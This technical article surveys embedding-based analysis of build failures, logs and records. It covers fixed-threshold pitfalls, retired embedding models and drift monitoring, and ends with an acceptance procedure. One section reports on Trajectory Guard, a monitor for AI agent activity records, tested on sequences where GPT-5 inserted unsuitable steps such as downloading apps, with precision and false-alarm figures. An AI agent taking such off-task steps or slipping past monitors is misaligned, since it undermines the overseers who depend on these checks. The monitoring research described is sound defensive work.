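The table shows their example, which compares three messages with "Invalid HTTP response {status code: 500}". The last column gives the similarity under the simplified model from the earlier sections, where similarity depends only on shared tokens.

| Message | Fine-tuned model | Shared tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Problem accessing API, message: Internal Server Error | 0.87 | 0.11 |
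| Invalid HTTP response {status code: 401} | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Compilation failed, see logs for details | 0.01 | 0 |

The match between values and messages is inferred from the order of the slide's text and the meaning of the codes. On the web, 500 means an internal server error and 401 means missing authorisation, so the first message describes the same fault in other words, and the second describes a different fault despite its nearly identical wording. The fine-tuned model correctly ranks the first message as more similar, whereas token overlap would favour the second. However, Merkel and Daley don't give the stock model's values, and a stock model may already have learned from web pages what 500 means. They also don't report the number of training pairs or the accuracy on real failures.

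In use, the system cuts each build's output into pieces, embeds them and discards routine ones such as "Build complete!". A vector database stores the rest for search, clustering and classification. Daley and Merkel, in *Improving and Automating Build Failure Investigations Using Semantic Embeddings*, present the system as work in progress for a product of their employer, Gradle. They warn mainly about text that looks like a failure but isn't one, such as an error message in a test that checks error messages, or an exception name in a code snippet. They consider human review of the results essential.

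### A documented failure at Intel

Intel runs hundreds of thousands of tests a day on some of its software, and hundreds of them fail. Towarek's *AI-based failure aggregation* describes a system that embeds each error message with a stock model and searches a database for similar ones. If it finds a match, it updates the existing bug report. Otherwise it opens a new report and starts searching for the code change that caused the failure.

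One of the tests compares two lists of numbers and reports the percentage of wrong values. In one build 2 per cent were wrong, and in another 80 per cent. The engineers wanted separate reports for these, but the system treated them as the same error, which is an example of the number problem from the earlier section occurring in a real system.

Towarek recommends fine-tuning on a small set of such cases, but gives no results from doing so. The test set for the fine-tuned model should contain percentages and templates that are absent from the training pairs, because a model can learn to separate 2% from 80% without learning to separate 5% from 60%. Extracting the percentage and comparing it directly would also be easy here.

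When asked about errors, Towarek remembered measuring recall of about 90 per cent on Intel's test data. The team mainly wanted to avoid merging different bugs, because duplicate reports do less harm. Recall does not measure wrong merges, so a system that merged everything would still have perfect recall.

### Training from scratch at Airbnb

Airbnb's operations staff review records of what users did on the site and flag sessions that need follow-up. *Can Language Models Accelerate Prototyping for Non-Language Data?* (González-Brenes, 2024) converts these activity logs to text, with a marker before each column's value and one line per session. The model uses BERT's architecture but not its pre-trained weights, because González-Brenes judged English text too unlike activity logs. He trained a new tokeniser and then the network on 1.4 million cases, first to fill in masked tokens and then to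 predict which cases staff would flag.

The training data runs from January 2023 to February 2024 and the test data is from March 2024, so the test resembles real use. The table gives average precision for flagging whole cases.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| BERT architecture, trained on the logs | 0.43 |
| Random forest on TF-IDF of word pairs, same text | 0.24 |
| Random forest on hand-made features | 0.23 |
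| Chance | 0.05 |

On the harder task of finding the individual sessions to mark, the best BERT version scored 0.24 and the best random forest 0.16.

The lead over TF-IDF is large, and both methods used the same text. The comparison with hand-made features is much weaker evidence, because those features came from an existing system built for a slightly different task, with somewhat different labels and training data. The study also didn't test stock BERT, so it can't show that English pre-training would have been useless. The reported test set size of a million cases is probably wrong, because the set has only 722,000 sessions and the training cases average more than six sessions each. About 100,000 cases would fit both that average and the monthly volume.

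Pre-training took about four days on one Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor. Fine-tuning took another four days for flagging cases and almost a week for marking sessions, while a random forest can train within hours. The model also drops everything after 512 tokens, and González-Brenes did not measure the effect of this truncation. His result supports training a text architecture on one's own records when there are a million labelled examples, but it is not evidence for using frozen embeddings from a model trained on prose.

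### Failures without an error message

An embedding model returns a well-formed vector even when part of the input is missing. The service described in Google's *Embeddings* documentation silently cuts off anything beyond 8,192 tokens. At Intel, the default was to keep the start of a long log, but the error was usually at the end, so Towarek advises keeping the end.

An alarm based on distance can also miss a payment of 10,000 from a customer who normally pays 100. This is an inference from the tests of numbers, and there seems to be no public report of a payment alarm failing this way. Intel's merged test failures are the closest documented case.

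### Thresholds that don't carry over

Many systems treat two records as the same when their cosine similarity reaches a fixed value such as 0.8. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested this threshold with six models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5 per cent of the pairs at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Precision in the table is the share of accepted pairs that belong to this group.

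| Model | Pairs accepted at 0.8 (%) | Precision (%) | Precision after calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5 | 73.4 | 80.3 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9 | 63.9 | 85.0 |
| bge-base | 41.8 | 52.3 | 84.9 |
| e5-base | 82.6 | 29.6 | 84.7 |
| gte-base | 84.5 | 29.0 | 82.8 |

A team that switched from all-mpnet to gte-base without changing the threshold would go from accepting one pair in six to five in six. An anomaly alarm with a fixed distance threshold would almost never go off. The two models rank similarly well, so the team would not see these problems in a standard benchmark.

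The last column shows the effect of a correction that Tacheny fitted separately for each model on 5,749 other rated pairs:

```
calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × cosine + b))
```

The numbers a and b stretch and shift the model's scores to match the human ratings, without embedding any text again. If a is positive, the pairs stay in the same order, so the correction can't fix the 8 to 15 per cent of comparisons between pairs that two models put in opposite orders. The corrected scale also applies only to the kind of rating used to fit it, and it no longer matched the ratings in two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. Sentence ratings therefore can't replace pairs from one's own logs.

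The same problem occurs with program code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) looked for functions that one device could take over from another and found that the right threshold differed between models by a factor of up to 1.73. Its method tries 200 thresholds for each model and keeps the highest one that still includes every pair approved by four separate compatibility checks. This needs no labels, but it needs a reliable rule that doesn't depend on the embedding.

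For an anomaly alarm, it is simpler to set the threshold as a percentile, such as the distance that 1 per cent of normal records exceed, and recalculate it for each new model. The percentage still has to suit the volume, since 1 per cent of a million messages a day is 10,000 alerts.

### Retired and replaced models

The best-documented failures are retirements of hosted models. Google announced in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* that it would retire embedding-001 in August 2025 and text-embedding-004 in January 2026. By February 2026, a developer had reported that both had stopped working, in the Google forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026). Google staff confirmed the retirement, and another user complained about having to recompute all embeddings. The operator of a discussion site reported the same error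 in *Discourse Gemini’s embedding-001 Call error*. These failures were at least obvious, because the service returned an error instead of a vector.

The same model name can have different retirement dates on different services. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, text-embedding-004 remains available on Google Cloud until April 2027.

Shutdown notices can also be wrong. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed customers a list of models due for shutdown that included text-embedding-3-small, but the model would stay, according to a correction in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Before that was clear, a user in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* pointed out that switching models would mean re-embedding the entire history. In November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns included no embedding models. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally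 available models, except when there are safety or compliance concerns, and programs can check for a shutdown date automatically.

A provider can also replace a model without changing the name that programs use to request it. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice from Google that requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview have gone to gemini-embedding-2 since 6 November 2026. Google states that both use the same embedding space, so this change should be harmless, but a program that checks only the model's name would not detect a harmful one.

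The move from gemini-embedding-001 to gemini-embedding-2 is riskier. Google describes the two models' vectors as incompatible and tells users to re-embed all their data, yet both models output 3,072 numbers by default. A database would therefore store a mixture of the two without an error, and similarities between old and new vectors would be meaningless. This mistake would be easy to make, but the failure is inferred, since no public report of it has turned up.

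In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) measured how well queries embedded with a new model search an index built with an old one. Each database held a million short texts or images. The score is the share of the new model's own top ten results that the search finds, relative to the share found after re-embedding the whole database with the new model.

| Change of model | No adapter | Rotation | Small neural network |
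|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to MPNet, news | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| MiniLM to MPNet, encyclopaedia texts | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.990 |
| MiniLM to MPNet, emotional messages | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.984 |
| Older to newer image model | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.978 |

An adapter converts each query vector from the new model into the old model's space. Vejendla trained the adapters on 20,000 texts embedded with both models, and they add less than 10 microseconds per query. They can keep a search running while re-embedding continues in the background. But the best adapter reached only 0.715 when the old vectors were averages of GloVe word vectors.

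The results without an adapter are surprisingly high. MiniLM's vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768, so they can't be compared directly, and the dimensions of separately trained models don't correspond anyway. A real mixed index could do far worse. The score also treats the new model's results as correct, which they may not be. *How not to implement Semantic Search in an existing project* (Beck, 2026) warns that a newer model can be worse for a particular use, such as searching program code.

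### Changed formats and drift monitors

A software release can reword hundreds of log messages at once. *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* notes that a detector may then report normal messages as anomalies because they differ from its training data. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* says LogAnomaly was designed partly to avoid such false alarms between retrainings. The low scores on the later period of the BGL log are evidence of this problem, though they also reflect new kinds of fault.

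Detectors may not give any warning when their assumptions no longer hold. *FAME* (2026), which looks for anomalies in single log messages, divides the types of failure among several specialised models before deployment. It cannot detect when a software upgrade has made this division obsolete, so a human expert has to decide when to redo it.

Teams can monitor the embeddings for drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in the data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists comparing embeddings as one technique, alongside fixed rules, thresholds and checks on subgroups of the data. Arize, a monitoring company, offers pre-trained models that embed structured data for this purpose, but its documentation gives no evidence of how accurately they detect drift.

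Measured results are easier to find for speech. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) compares the embeddings of new recordings with the regions that the training data occupied. Alerts were often frequent on unfamiliar datasets, as intended, but they were also fairly common on some familiar ones, partly because genuine recordings had drifted. An alert therefore shows that the data looks different, but the detector may still be working.

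On records, a drift monitor based on text embeddings shares the weaknesses of the embeddings. If one payment in a hundred becomes a hundred times larger, and this hardly moves the vector of each affected payment, the day's average vector will move only a hundredth as far. Tracking the day's largest amount would reveal the change at once. An equally simple check for format changes is to track the share of messages whose template first appeared that day. If that share jumps right after a release while the rate of failed payments stays the same, the likely cause is new wording.

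### Monitoring the activity of AI agents

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, leave records much like event logs. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested whether embeddings can reveal faulty sequences of steps in these records. The main test set has 1,000 normal sequences and 836 faulty ones. GPT-5 made the faulty ones by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal sequences. In a telecoms task, for example, it added a search for new apps to download.

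The simplest detectors averaged the stock embeddings of all the steps and looked for outliers. Trajectory Guard, Advani's own model, was trained on 5,752 normal sequences. One part checks whether the steps fit the task, and another reads the step vectors in order and reconstructs the sequence, which should work poorly for unusual sequences. The row for raising an alarm on every sequence is calculated from the size of the test set.

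| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Averaged embeddings, one-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Alarm on every sequence | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Averaged embeddings, autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

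Two of the detectors that used averaged embeddings did no better than picking sequences at random, because their precision was no higher than the share of faulty sequences. Advani blames the averaging, which dilutes the effect of a single bad step. Fine-tuning MiniLM to match tasks with their steps raised F1 to about 0.82, but the fine-tuned model did not transfer well between formats, such as plain commands and structured tool calls.

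Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per sequence, compared with at least 557 for the language models used as judges. Those judges are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones might be more accurate. The inserted steps also make faulty sequences longer, and the study doesn't include a baseline that only counts steps.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply about 49 false alarms on the 1,000 normal sequences. If only 1 per cent of an agent's sequences were faulty, the precision would be:

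```
true alarms     0.91 × 0.01  = 0.0091
false alarms    0.049 × 0.99 = 0.0485
precision       0.0091 / (0.0091 + 0.0485) = 0.16
```

Trajectory Guard had a recall of 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside collections of recorded failures. Neither collection includes normal sequences, so these results don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every sequence would have had a recall of 1. Trajectory Guard may also have flagged some sequences because their format was unfamiliar.

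### An acceptance procedure

A system that relies on embeddings should pass a fixed set of tests before it goes live, and again after every change to the model, the text format or the log source.

1. Split the records by time. Train on the oldest, set thresholds on the next period and test on the latest.
2. Run the collapse checks on these records, including the mean similarity within a single template.
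3. Build minimal pairs for every change that matters (numbers, dates and outcomes) and for changes that should not matter, such as a new identifier.
4. Run a plain baseline on the same period with the same number of alerts.
5. Write down the pass marks before looking at the results.

In this invented example, a bank wants an alarm for payments unlike a customer's earlier ones. Each payment's score is its distance to the nearest earlier payment by the same customer. The earlier payments come from January to August, and the team sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of normal payments in September and October exceed it. For the November test, the team picks 200 customers whose payments have all succeeded and been similar in size. It takes one payment from each customer and makes five altered copies of it.

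| Change | Pass mark | Alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount × 100 | at least 190 | 62 | fail |
| Date a year too early | at least 190 | 18 | fail |
| "Succeeded" becomes "reversed" | at least 190 | 194 | pass |
| New transaction number | at most 10 | 5 | pass |
| Same message in the next release's wording | at most 10 | 171 | fail |

The pass mark of 190 out of 200 is strict enough to be useful. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of such changes on average has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing, while one that catches 97 per cent has about a 96 per cent chance.

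Instead of training the model further, the team can compare each amount with the customer's largest earlier payment, and each date with the time the message arrived. To handle the new wording, it can re-embed earlier payments in the new format before the release. It then repeats all five tests on the whole system, because a rule that catches large amounts may also add false alarms.

The test compares the embedding system with a baseline of template counts and simple rules on the 100 incidents that staff confirmed in November. Each system may raise 500 alerts. The baseline finds 70 incidents and the embedding system finds 78. Both find the same 64, so the embedding system alone finds 14 and the baseline alone finds 6. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. A sensible pass mark would be 15 of the 20, which brings that chance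 below 5 per cent, so the result does not yet justify using embeddings. The same ratio over two months, 28 to 12, would pass. The team should therefore fix the length of the test in advance instead of extending it until the result is favourable.

A live system needs a note of how each vector was made. Beck points out that this information is lost if a database stores only the vectors. For vectors made from records, the note should include the model and its version, the text format, the number of dimensions and any task prefix. Google stresses that the prefix has to be consistent between the stored texts and the queries.

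A daily check can detect when a model changes but its name stays the same. The system embeds the same 100 records every day and compares the vectors with stored copies. Their similarity should stay at 1, apart from rounding. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, guards against a similar risk in the language model that grades its results. After each run, it saves the model's identity, the average scores and the alert rate, and compares them with earlier runs.

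When the model changes, OpenAI advises running representative requests on both versions before switching. For embeddings, this means building a second index from all stored records, recalculating the threshold and repeating the whole procedure. If the provider still runs the old model, the old index should stay in service until the new one has passed.
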